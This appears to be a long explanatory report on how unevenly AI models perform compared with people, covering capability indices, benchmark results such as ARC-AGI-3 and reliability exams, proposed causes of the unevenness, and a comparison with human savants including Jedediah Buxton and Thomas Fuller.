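Clipping scores at ±3 standard deviations hides differences at both ends. Suppose a test has no maximum score, and a model scores 4 standard deviations above people on one task and 12 above them on another. Both scores count as 3, so the model looks perfectly smooth. At the lower end, suppose people average 99% on an easy counting task, with a standard deviation of 2 points. A model that scores 90% is 4.5 standard deviations below them and gets the same −3 as a model that scores zero, so improving a model from zero to 90% would not change the index. This is a serious drawback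 because people are most surprised by failures on easy tasks.

Morris and colleagues offered their figures only as an illustration and left measuring real models to later research. The index is best for comparing successive models on a fixed and varied list of tasks, but as a single number it is much less informative than the z-scores it is calculated from.

### Ten abilities from human testing

Hendrycks and colleagues based their profile on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. It has ten abilities, each worth up to 10 points, and a total of 100 is the level of a well-educated adult.

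| Ability | Examples of what it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | science, history, common sense | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | comprehension, composition | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | deduction, planning, finding a rule | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | holding and updating information | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | keeping new facts, stories and procedures | 0 | 0 |
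| Long-term memory retrieval | fluent recall without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | interpreting and producing images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | reading, searching, reacting | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The total roughly doubled in two years. Reasoning, mathematics and hearing gained the most, while the scores for storing memories, retrieving them, and speed didn't change. As a result, the profile became slightly more uneven, with the standard deviation across the ten abilities rising from 2.7 points to 3.1, whereas the index for the two Gemini models fell.

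These results are compatible because Hendrycks and colleagues' scale stops at the level of an educated adult. GPT-5 got 10 points in mathematics for matching such an adult, and a model that proves famous conjectures couldn't get more. Their profile measures how far models fall short of people in each ability, but not how far they exceed them. Hendrycks and colleagues also chose to weight the abilities equally, so an adult who couldn't store any new memories would lose only 10 points out of 100, despite needing constant care. They don't treat the score as a direct predictor of automation.

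The profile is also old for this field. Hendrycks and colleagues' project page still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, so we can't tell from it whether the zero for storing memories also applies to the models of late 2026.

### People and models on the same scales

The Epoch Capabilities Index puts all models on one scale, but people don't fit on it well. Most people solve nearly all of the simpler abstract puzzles and do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions. Many models have done the opposite. A scale that gives each test a single difficulty can't fit both groups, because the test that is harder for most people is easier for those models.

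An extension of the index from about the beginning of September 2026 has four scales instead of one, and treats nine tiers of people, from average adults to committees of experts, as test-takers alongside the models. Each test-taker has four skills, θ₁ to θ₄. Each test has a difficulty *d*, a score *f* that guessing alone would earn, and four weights, *a*₁ to *a*₄, for how much each skill counts:

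expected score = *f* + (1 − *f*) / (1 + e^(−(*a*₁θ₁ + *a*₂θ₂ + *a*₃θ₃ + *a*₄θ₄ − *d*)))

The four-scale index adds skills together, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another. Conway and colleagues' theory of human test scores assumes that it can't. A version of the index in which a test needs all its skills at once did not converge.

They named each scale after the tests that depend on it most.

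| Scale | Typical tests | Best models compared with people | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | graduate science questions, hard mathematics | above every human tier | already passed |
| Agentic capabilities | long tasks on a computer | about level with a skilled generalist | past committees of experts by mid-2027 |
| Fluid intelligence | abstract visual puzzles | above average adults, below experts | level with domain experts by spring 2027, past top performers by mid-2028 |
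| Older question-answering tests | general knowledge, simple reading | apparently below people | none |

AI's lead in science is better evidence of broad knowledge than of research ability. On one set of chemistry questions, domain experts scored 43% and the best model 81%, because no chemist remembers all of chemistry. People's apparent lead on the older tests is probably not evidence of a real one, since no leading model of 2026 had been run on the tests that define that scale.

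These estimates rest on little data. Only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and test had a score, and the average test-taker had about six scores. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the same calculation produced different sets of scales. The builders therefore required experts to be at least as good as generalists on every skill, and favored estimates in which each new model was better than its predecessor. Both assumptions are reasonable, but the first builds something like the human positive manifold into the result, so the index can't serve as evidence that human skills are positively correlated.

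Even with these assumptions, four of the ten final runs placed people differently relative to the models than the other six did. In those four, the best models were still below the average adult on abstract puzzles, and would soon pass every human tier on agentic tasks. Both groups fitted the scores equally well, so the data couldn't show whether the best models of August 2026 had overtaken ordinary people at abstract puzzles, let alone when they would overtake experts.

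### ARC-AGI-3 from March to November 2026

ARC-AGI-3, a newer test of unfamiliar problems, gives an early check on the forecast for fluid intelligence. It is a set of abstract, turn-based games without instructions, so players have to explore to work out each game's goal and rules. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1%.

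Later that year, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% at a cost of about $19,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of the levels. It turned the unfamiliar games into logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% in November, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

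Both models got these scores with software adapted to OpenAI's models. GPT-6.2 Astra got a perfect score with that software but scored 70.3% on the standard setup, so "the model's score" is ambiguous unless the setup is specified. For GPT-6 Astra, the adapted software kept the model's earlier reasoning available between requests and condensed long histories. This suggests that some of a model's measured weakness in unfamiliar games comes from losing its earlier reasoning, which whoever runs the model can largely prevent.

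The forecast that models would reach expert level in fluid intelligence only in spring 2027 now looks slow, but this result doesn't refute it. ARC Prize compared GPT-6 Astra with the median person it tested, not with experts. The fluid-intelligence scale also uses other puzzles, mainly the two earlier ARC-AGI tests and a test of predicting how objects move. Mowshowitz also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. Scores this close to full marks make it hard to test a forecast about the remaining gap.

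### The same easy question sixteen times

A model may be capable of an easy task and still not do it correctly every time. Kelly and colleagues designed Humanity's First Exam, which includes the mug-counting question, to measure this. Its 544 questions form 136 families of four, each with one original question and three close variants. A model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on each of four attempts, or sixteen correct answers in total (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

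The original questions had to be easy to explain, solvable without special knowledge, and surprising for a leading model to get wrong. One shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that 316 questions include an image and 228 are text only, and that Google DeepMind keeps 432 of them private so that developers can't train models on them.

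The five best models averaged 85.8% under the sixteen-answer rule, but all scored 100% on a lenient version that requires only one success in four tries, so they had the abilities the exam tests. The lenient and strict scores differed by 7.6 percentage points for the most consistent of the 18 models and by 80.1 for the least consistent. According to Faisal, GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with 97.8% of single answers and 92.4% of families correct, while Claude Fable 5.2 got 73.7% of families correct.

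Faisal reports that the human raters who checked the questions averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, so the best models were more accurate than the raters. This was despite a rule that favoured the raters, since an original question stayed in the exam only if at least three of the four answered it correctly. Faisal gives no human figure for sixteen answers in a row, but people get bored and misread things, so they might do badly too. The exam shows that the best models make mistakes that look absurd to us, but these figures don't show that they make more mistakes than people.

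The size of the drop also shows that the models' mistakes cluster in a minority of families. If a model were right 97% of the time, with mistakes spread evenly and independently over all questions, it would answer sixteen in a row correctly with probability 0.97¹⁶, or 61%. The top five models did so 85.8% of the time. If all their mistakes fell in the 14% of families that they failed, their error rate would be about one in five in those families and zero everywhere else.

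This matters for AI agents, which do jobs with many steps. Rojas warns that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy can still fail most multi-step tasks, because small error rates compound. If errors were independent, a model with 97% accuracy would fail more than half the time on tasks of about 23 steps or more. When errors cluster in certain kinds of step, a job made only of steps the model handles reliably could run much longer, while a job that repeatedly requires it to judge positions in a picture would soon fail. An employer can't tell from the average accuracy which kind of job it has.

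### Uneven or unreliable

Unevenness and unreliability are easy to confuse because both can lead to wrong answers to easy questions. Suppose two hypothetical models attempt a set of tasks that people always get right. Model A always succeeds at half of the tasks and always fails at the other half, while Model B has a 50% chance of success on each try at any task. Both average 50% when they try each task once, but repeated tries distinguish them because only Model B's results on the same task vary.

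| | Model A (uneven) | Model B (unreliable) |
|---|---|---|
| Right on a single try | 50% | 50% |
| Right at least once in four tries | 50% | 94% |
| Right on all four tries | 50% | 6% |

More generally, let *p*ᵢ be a model's chance of success on task *i* and *p̄* the average over all tasks. The variance of a single result, counted as 1 for right and 0 for wrong, splits into two parts:

*p̄*(1 − *p̄*) = variance of *p*ᵢ across tasks + average of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)

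The variance across tasks measures a model's unevenness, at least when people succeed equally often at every task. The rest of the total variance measures its unreliability. Both models have a total variance of 0.25, which comes entirely from unevenness for A and entirely from unreliability for B.

The remedies differ too. Someone using model B can ask several times and keep the majority answer, or check each answer and retry the failures. Asking model A again doesn't help, but a user who knows which tasks it fails at can predict every failure.

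Real models have both problems. Haznitrama and colleagues ran their box-searching game three times for each model under identical conditions. On the easy picture version, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 out of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.38, so one run's score was a poor guide to the next. Gemini 3 Pro scored a perfect 1.00 on all three runs of the easy version, then averaged 0.79 with a standard deviation of 0.24 on the hard one. The newer model was still unreliable, but on harder tasks.

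Humanity's First Exam mostly shows unreliability, at least for the best models. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found a pattern closer to model A. It gave eight models three tries at each of 2,876 questions about pictures, such as how many eggs three trays can hold. GPT-6 Astra did best, but it still failed all three tries on 34.4% of the questions overall and on 72.5% of the counting questions. Because three tries can at most triple the success rate, its average chance of success on a single try at a counting question must have been between about 9% and 27.5%, a weakness that repetition alone won't fix.

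Both exams exaggerate the problem because of how their questions were chosen. Su and colleagues kept a question only if three people had all answered it correctly, which pushes the human score towards 100%. They then dropped questions that the models had mastered, which lowers the models' scores. Kelly and colleagues used a milder filter, under which a single mistake by a small, cheap model could be enough to keep a question. That probably explains much of why scores on their exam are so much higher.

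### Weaknesses that have closed and weaknesses that remain

The strongest contrast in this evidence is within one model. GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games in fewer actions than the median person but couldn't reliably count objects in a photograph, which seems a much simpler skill. As recently as March 2026, learning the rules of something new was a standard example of what AI couldn't do. By November, the best models, given suitable software, did about as well as people on the main test of this skill.

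AI models often compare better with people on text than on pictures. In the text versions of all three of Haznitrama and colleagues' tests, the best models matched or exceeded the range of the human volunteers, but the models did worse with pictures. People found the matrix puzzles harder as text. Nine volunteers got 43% to 44% right when the patterns were strings of characters, compared with 81% for people who saw figures. GPT-5 got 54% to 61% on the text version, depending on whether it chose from a list or wrote its own answer. An employer who knew only the picture scores would misjudge how models and people compare at the same kind of reasoning.

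Models do much better on some visual tasks than on others. On Su and colleagues' questions, GPT-6 Astra solved 83.4% of those about fine differences between images and 82.5% of those about structured material such as charts, but only 31.7% in the category that includes counting. The Chinese model Qwen-3.8-Max scored lower overall but did better at reading text in pictures, with 62.7% against Astra's 58.0%. Spatial judgment is another weak point. Rojas reports that in Humanity's First Exam, misjudged positions, directions or paths accounted for 31% of wrong answers, and miscounted objects for 23%. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with these questions than with text.

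Long-term memory is harder to judge. It had the lowest score in Hendrycks and colleagues' profile, but the late-2026 exams described here consist of separate questions or short games, so they don't test whether a model retains something a month after being taught it.

When several models fail the same task, they tend to fail for the same reason. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) covers 24 models and 522 tasks that call for intuitive judgments about pictures, such as whether an object would fit somewhere. Of 8,573 failed first attempts, 53% came from misperceiving something visible, 41% from wrong inferences about what the picture implied but didn't show, and 5% from faulty abstract reasoning. On tasks that five or more models failed, typically 80% of the failures had the same cause. Using one company's model to check another's reading of a picture therefore gives less protection against mistakes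 than people would expect if they think of it as a second human opinion.

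## Why machines find different things hard

Models from different companies often fail the same tasks, which suggests that their weaknesses have common causes. Proposed causes include what the models learn from, what their training rewards, what their developers choose to work on, and how their networks are built. The oldest explanation is instead about why some hard things feel easy to people.

### Skills that evolution refined

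In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but that giving them a one-year-old's perception and mobility was difficult or impossible. This is known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that natural selection has refined seeing and moving over a vast stretch of time, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. Our brains are so good at seeing and walking that we do both without effort, but we are still bad at reasoning, so it feels hard. Arithmetic is the clearest example. Moravec's essay *The Universal Robot* describes how William Shanks spent years calculating 707 digits of pi by hand, and how a mistake made every digit after the 527th wrong. A computer calculated more than a billion digits in 1989.

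Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, refined the argument in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024). Erdil points out that the human genome holds a few hundred megabytes of information, while the brain's connections would take about 100 terabytes to record. Evolution therefore can't have stored finished skills in our genes. It could only improve the brain's design and way of learning, and it did this most for skills that were old and valuable for survival and reproduction. Basic communication is also old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil argues that communicating well has little value when everyone around you does it badly, so there was little selection for it.

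Erdil also explains why the refined skills look easy. We judge a task's difficulty by how far the best people are ahead of ordinary people, and nearly everyone is about equally good at the skills evolution has refined most. If that is right, tasks with a wide gap between ordinary and outstanding people should be automated early. In December 2024 Erdil forecast that the abstract parts of mathematics and software engineering would be automated before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons. AI's rapid advances in mathematics since then fit that forecast.

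The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. Researchers rarely discuss tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as judging how bright an image is, or tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Leaving these out can make the paradox appear even when difficulty for people and difficulty for machines are unrelated. Suppose there are 100 tasks of each kind: easy for both, hard for both, easy only for people, and easy only for machines. The correlation between the two difficulties is then zero. If researchers ignore 90 of the tasks that are easy for both and 90 of those that are hard for both, the correlation among the remaining tasks is −0.82.

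Narayanan adds that the paradox did not help predict when there would be a breakthrough on a hard problem. Object recognition was a standard example of a skill machines lacked until deep learning greatly improved it around 2012. Most of the scientific ideas behind that breakthrough already existed when Moravec's book came out.

Evolution also can't explain why language models are bad at counting. Counting long rows exactly is a recent human skill, and a few lines of ordinary code do it perfectly. Moravec was writing about programs that people wrote by hand. Today's models learn from examples, so we need to look at those examples to understand why the models find some tasks hard.

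### What the training text contains

A language model first learns by predicting the next word in a huge collection of text, mostly from the internet. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, argued that this should leave traces even in tasks where probability is irrelevant. By Bayes' rule, the most probable output for a given input is the one that maximises

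P(input | output) × P(output)

The last term is how common the output is as a piece of text. Suppose a model is decoding a message and has two candidate answers. The correct one fits the coded text ten times better, but the wrong one is a hundred times more common, so the product is ten times higher for the wrong answer.

McCoy and colleagues found the effect in GPT-4, which also did worse on rarer kinds of task. For example, it was good at decoding text in which each letter had been shifted by 13 places, but bad at decoding a shift of 12, although the two tasks are equally complex. A shift of 13 is a popular way to hide spoilers online, and appears there over 100 times as often as a shift of 12.

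OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was an early model trained specifically to reason before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave it some of the same tests in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*.

| Task | Model | Common answer or version | Rare answer or version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a list of words | GPT-4 | 97% | 53% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | GPT-4 | 42% | 23% |
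| Decoding a shift cipher | o1 | 92% | 47% |
| Making acronyms from first or second letters | o1 | 100% | 99.9% |

Reasoning nearly removed the penalty for rare tasks but not the penalty for unlikely answers. Some of the rare-task penalty was only hidden. o1 wrote far more reasoning text for the second-letter acronyms, and when the researchers made the sorting task harder, o1 again did better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) describes a similar problem in DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. R1 decoded a cipher correctly, but its reasoning repeatedly flagged the answer as possibly wrong because it wasn't sensible English. In the reverse task, R1 worked through the steps correctly but then gave the wrong final answer.

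These models are now old, but much newer ones still fail a simpler test. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) showed 205 models rows of identical items and asked how many there were. They defined a model's counting capacity as the length up to which it gives the exact number more often than not. The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5 reached 317 with only a few isolated errors, then went from succeeding to failing within a narrow range of lengths.

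Many of the wrong answers are round numbers, as we would expect from models that learn from text, where round numbers are common. But training text doesn't explain all the errors. When Dai and Fan asked for the answer in words or as separate digits, the limit didn't move in any consistent direction, so the errors start before the model writes the number.

### Answers that a computer can check

After learning from text, most leading models go through reinforcement learning, in which they try tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Rewards are easiest to assign for verifiable tasks, whose results can be checked quickly and reliably. For example, a model attempts a mathematics problem several times, a program compares each answer with the known one, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

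In a common version, training weights each attempt by its reward minus the average reward for that problem. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so the right attempts get a weight of +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore need large numbers of problems that the model can solve sometimes but not always.

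In late 2025 Karpathy argued that this makes checkability the best guide to what AI will automate first. A model can practise a task if it can restart at will, make many quick attempts and get an automatic score for each. AI should be strongest at tasks that meet these conditions, such as mathematics and programming, and lag in strategy or creative work. Narayanan similarly points out that no program can immediately and accurately grade millions of legal arguments. Because a computer can check a formal proof, the recent advances in mathematics fit this explanation as well as they fit Erdil's, so they aren't evidence for one over the other. Morris and colleagues also suggest that verifiable rewards may increase jaggedness, but they didn't measure it.

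How uneven this makes a model depends on whether the skills carry over to other work, which can depend on the training method. In 2025 Maggie Huan and colleagues examined more than 20 open-weight models with extra training in reasoning. In most of those that did well in mathematics, the gains hadn't carried over to other fields. The team then trained copies of one model on mathematics alone, using different methods. The gains from reinforcement learning carried over well, but training the model to imitate worked solutions often damaged its general abilities.

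There is also some evidence of transfer to skills that are hard to check. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) estimated separate abilities for 15 models. As expected, reasoning models such as o1 were stronger in logic and mathematics, but they were also better at working out what people believe, want and feel. The tests were written questions with known answers, which are very different from a real dispute between colleagues.

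Checkability doesn't explain the counting failures. A program can easily produce endless rows of letters and mark the answers, so by Karpathy's argument counting should be one of the first skills that models perfect. But a task that is easy to practise is no use for training unless someone has set up the practice.

### What developers choose to work on

Developers decide which data to buy, which practice tasks to build and which weaknesses to fix first. Epoch AI notes that developers are investing heavily in specialised material, including practice environments for particular industries. It also found that Claude models shared an unusual profile, strong at agentic work and weaker at vision and mathematics. That profile looks like the result of such a choice.

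Similar differences appear between closely related skills. In *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026) asked models, mostly from 2025 or earlier, for as many distinct, coherent ideas as they could produce on general and scientific questions. Scores on the two types of question correlated at 0.76 across models, but OpenAI's models did relatively better on the general questions and Anthropic's on the scientific ones. Mathur and colleagues think differences in training data or design probably explain this, although they couldn't observe either.

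This explanation works better for differences between companies than for weaknesses they all share, unless they all neglected the same skill. They could plausibly have neglected counting rows of letters, since few customers pay for it. Neglect is much less plausible for reading pictures, because developers have worked on vision for years and advertise their scores.

### How the models are built

A language model usually receives a picture as a sequence of numerical codes for small patches, and details can get lost before any reasoning starts. This could explain why a model solves a puzzle given as text but fails the same puzzle given as a picture. It doesn't explain why models read charts so much better than they count objects, since charts and pictures of objects reach the model in the same form.

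In studies of counting, models that miscounted had much of the information they needed but failed to turn it into an answer. Dai and Fan could estimate the running count from the internal activity of six open-weight models. Beyond a model's counting limit, the signal in the early layers still rose with the true number, but in the last layer it fell. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) similarly found that when chat models miscounted short lists of words, the true count was usually still readable inside the network.

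Dai and Fan measured how writing out the reasoning affects counting in 77 pairs of settings, each pair using the same model with reasoning on and off. The median change in counting capacity was zero, although reasoning typically used 224 times as much text. Their explanation is that a note such as "100 so far" helps only if the model can find its place again, and nothing in a row of identical items marks that place. Models did much better on long tasks where they could write down the running result and find it again, handling loads up to several times their counting capacity.

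This is a limit of current models, but not necessarily of their basic design. Most of the 205 models use some form of the transformer, yet the largest capacity is about 100 times the smallest. A model that can run code can also use it to count instead.

A more basic difference is that practice changes a person's brain, while a model's parameters normally stay fixed after release. Anything the model learns in a conversation exists only in the text it can still read. That text is gone when a new session starts, unless software saves it and supplies it again. Good notes can replace some of this missing memory, as they did when GPT-6 Astra played unfamiliar games. But notes work best for facts and plans, and it's harder to write down the kind of skill an apprentice builds over a year of practice.

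### One deep ability or many separate ones

These causes matter for forecasting because they affect how progress in one skill spreads to others. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability improves them all. In the "contingent" world, abilities are separate and developers have to work on each one. Scores still rise together in this world, because customers want models that can do many things and developers pay to improve all of them.

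The history of AI offers examples of both. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, was better than any person at the game and could do nothing else. A few years later, language models trained on loosely selected web text overtook specialised systems at many language tasks without being trained for each one. We can't settle the question with benchmark scores, because they look much the same in both worlds. The heavy spending on specialised data is evidence for the contingent world, but it isn't conclusive, because developers might still get broad benefits from that data.

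Epoch AI proposes finding an unusual skill that developers haven't trained for and checking whether scores on it follow general capability. Counting identical items is close to such a skill. From the earliest group of models in Dai and Fan's study to the latest, median counting capacity rose only 1.6-fold, while the amount of text a model could take in rose about 80-fold. Knowledge and coding scores were related to counting only weakly, or only through general capability. From these results, the link between skills seems contingent on what developers train for. However, counting was related to the length of task a model can complete, as measured by the research group METR, even after Dai and Fan controlled for general capability. Counting and long tasks may both depend on keeping track of everything that has happened so far, which would be a shared ability that knowledge and coding tests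 mostly don't measure.

Huan and colleagues ran a more direct test by training a model on mathematics alone and measuring its other skills. The training could improve performance in other fields, which wouldn't happen if skills were entirely separate. But the effect depended on the training method more than we would expect if all skills rested on the same foundations. The evidence is consistent with skills sharing some foundations but still needing separate work.

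The balance affects how long broad progress can last. In a mostly contingent world, models could keep improving at nearly everything, but only while developers could afford each improvement.

### Whether models generalize worse than people

Ilya Sutskever, who cofounded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, argued in autumn 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this a very fundamental problem. Mitchell quotes him in The Yale Review and describes supporting evidence from Apple. Researchers there added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems, such as that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average. All the models they tested did substantially worse with these details added.

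The strongest evidence against the idea that models are generally unable to deal with anything new is GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. This evidence is not conclusive, because the model used adapted software and may have practised on games of a similar style.

Sutskever's claim looks stronger when we compare how much experience people and models need. Erdil estimates that a brain performs 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations a second, which comes to 10²³ to 10²⁵ over roughly a billion seconds, or about 30 years. Erdil also estimates that the leading AI systems of 2024 already used at least that much computation, and far more data than a person encounters in a lifetime. People apparently learn more from each example. The counting results also support Sutskever's claim, since a person who can count 317 letters can count 400. So the best models of 2026 can solve some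 unfamiliar problems as well as people do, but they need far more training to do it, and they still fail to extend some very simple skills.

### Why human difficulty is a poor guide

People find a task hard when it takes long practice, strains their memory or requires knowledge that few have. The same task may be easy for a model because its training text covers it well or because the model could practise it with automatic checking. A task that adults find trivial may be hard for a model because it involves a rare format or requires keeping a running total with nothing in the text to mark the model's place.

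Studies that compare the two kinds of difficulty disagree about how closely they are related.

- *HUME* (2025) compared people and models across 19 combinations of task and language. Tasks that people did well on also tended to go well for models, with a rank correlation of 0.52.
- *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) found no reliable relationship in the grading of short answers. Human graders disagreed where the marking rules were vague, while models seemed to have trouble with things like children's spelling.
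- *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) looked at problems that ask for the best explanation of some facts. Questions that took people longer also drew more reasoning text from models, even after adjusting for the length of the question.

As models improve, what they find hard may more closely match what people find hard. In Haznitrama and colleagues' tests, only the two strongest models found the same conditions hard as people did. Models don't reliably predict which questions people will find hard, though. According to *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), larger models tended to agree with one another about difficulty but still misjudged what real students found hard.

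### Rating tasks by what they demand

Zhou and colleagues' method, called ADeLe (short for annotated demand levels), replaces a single measure of difficulty with 18 separate demands. Eleven are abilities such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and understanding other minds. Five are fields of knowledge. The other two are how unusual the task is and how long a competent person would need for it. Each demand is rated on a scale from 0 (not required) to 5 or more. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks using a written guide that describes every level with examples. On a sample, GPT-4o's ratings agreed closely with those of five people.

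A model's ability on each scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time on questions where no other demand is higher. Llama-3.1-405B, an open-weight model from Meta, scored 4.3 for natural science. Unlike a percentage score, this figure shouldn't change if someone adds harder questions to the test.

Comparing a model's abilities with a task's demands predicts whether the model will succeed and shows why. In Zhou and colleagues' example, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model should fail because the task demands 4 on the second scale and the model has only 2, and its strength on the third scale doesn't make up for this. Averaging would hide the shortfall, since the model's abilities average 2.25 and the task's demands only 1.25.

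To make predictions, the researchers train a small statistical model on the demand ratings and one AI model's past results. The ADeLe Team measure how well this works by the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher predicted probability of success than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would score 0.5. For GPT-4o, the score was 0.88 on new questions from familiar tasks and 0.85 on new tasks, and the averages over all 15 models were about 0.82 and 0.80. Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks. That figure probably comes from the 0.88, which applies to familiar tasks and isn't a percentage of correct predictions.

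The small drop from familiar to new tasks is the most useful result, because employers mostly want to know about work that no benchmark covers. The method also helps explain contradictory claims about whether AI can reason. Microsoft notes that one model can score above 90% on easy reasoning tests and below 15% on hard ones.

ADeLe's first version covers only text, so it can't predict failures on tasks involving pictures, and the newest models in the study date from around the beginning of 2025. More capable models aren't necessarily more predictable. On entirely new tasks, its predictions scored 0.81 for o1, lower than for the older GPT-4o.

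## Whether AI resembles a human savant

Savants have a developmental or neurological disability and one or a few skills far above their general level. Chess programs resembled them fairly closely, but the general AI models of late 2026 resemble them much less because they are strong in many areas at once. A savant seems the closest human comparison for a system that proves theorems but miscounts coffee mugs, and the philosopher Susan Schneider has named a class of AI "savant systems" after them.

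### What savant syndrome is

Darold Treffert, a psychiatrist, followed some savants for nearly 30 years. His paper *The savant syndrome* (2009) lists five areas in which savants' skills usually occur: music, art, calendar calculating (naming the weekday of any date), mathematics, and mechanical or spatial skills. Most savants have a single special skill, and all have an exceptional memory in the area of their skill. About half are autistic, and the rest have another developmental disability or a brain injury or disease.

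Savant skills vary enormously in level. The most common, at the lower end, is memorising things like number plates or sports results. A few savants are "prodigious", meaning that their skill would be spectacular in anyone. Treffert estimated that fewer than 100 known prodigious savants were alive at the time. The artist Stephen Wiltshire, for example, flew over Rome in a helicopter for 45 minutes and then spent three days drawing the city accurately, street by street.

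How common savant skills are depends on how they are defined. Treffert's figure of up to one in ten autistic people comes from a 1978 survey by Bernard Rimland, in which parents reported special abilities in 531 of 5,400 autistic children. Beate Hermelin, a psychologist who studied savants for 20 years, put the figure as low as "one or two in 200". Meilleur, Jelenic and Mottron (2014), in *Prevalence of Clinically and Empirically Defined Talents and Strengths in Autism*, found a talent in 62.6% of 254 autistic people. But they counted any skill that, according to parents, had at any time been above both the person's general level and the level expected for their age.

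Formal tests don't settle the matter, because researchers still have to choose a cut-off. Meilleur and colleagues describe a study by Patricia Howlin's team that used the subtests of the Wechsler intelligence scales. A person counted as having an exceptional skill if they scored at least one standard deviation above the population average on a subtest and at least two above their own average. About 26% of the autistic people tested did so. Roughly one person in six in the general population scores at least one standard deviation above average on any given subtest, so this cut-off is far below the level of Wiltshire's drawing. The results also depend on who judges. According to Simply Psychology's *Identification Of Exceptional Skills In Autistic Children*, in a 2023 study of autistic schoolchildren, parents reported exceptional skills in 53% of the children and teachers in 21%, while a psychologist's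 assessment found them in 29%.

Treffert (2013) notes in *Savant Syndrome* that most savants have a measured IQ between 50 and 70, which is two to just over three standard deviations below average, but some score 125 or more. He also warns that these tests depend heavily on language, which many autistic people find difficult. A single score also misses much of what Leslie Lemke, a blind American pianist, can do. His measured IQ is 58, from a test whose visual part he couldn't take. At one concert he played a piece he had never heard along with another pianist, about three seconds behind, taking in new music while playing what he had just heard.

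In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) write that many autistic people object to the concept of savant syndrome, partly because others have so often stereotyped them as savants. The paper cites Joseph Straus, who recommends treating savant skills as part of normal human variation instead of as a medical condition.

### Jedediah Buxton and Thomas Fuller

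Treffert writes that the first scientific account of a savant was a 1783 article about Jedediah Buxton (1707–1772), an English farm labourer. Buxton couldn't write, but he could pause a long calculation and resume it months later. He once worked out the value of a farthing (1/960 of a pound) doubled 139 times, which in pounds is a 39-digit number. The Royal Society tested him in London in 1754. During that visit he saw *Richard III* at Drury Lane and spent the performance counting the words spoken by the actor David Garrick.

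Thomas Fuller was about 14 when slave traders took him from West Africa to Virginia in 1724. When he was about 70, two visitors asked him how many seconds a person aged 70 years, 17 days and 12 hours had lived. According to MacTutor's *Thomas Fuller*, he answered 2,210,500,800 after a minute and a half. One of the visitors, working with a pen, told him the figure was too high. Fuller replied that the man had forgotten the leap years. Fuller was right, because 70 years of 365 days, 17 leap days and another 17.5 days make 25,584.5 days, or 2,210,500,800 seconds.

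Treffert quotes an early description of Fuller as a man who understood scarcely anything more complex than counting. That is hard to reconcile with his answer, which accounted for a feature of the calendar that an educated man forgot. Nobody had taught him to read or write. According to MacTutor, he probably learned to calculate in Africa. The abolitionist Thomas Clarkson described brokers there who worked out complicated trades in their heads and caught the mistakes of Europeans using pen and paper. An obituary that Scott Williams quotes in *BENJAMIN BANNEKER* suggests that if Fuller had had equal opportunities, even a Newton need not have been ashamed to call him "a Brother in Science".

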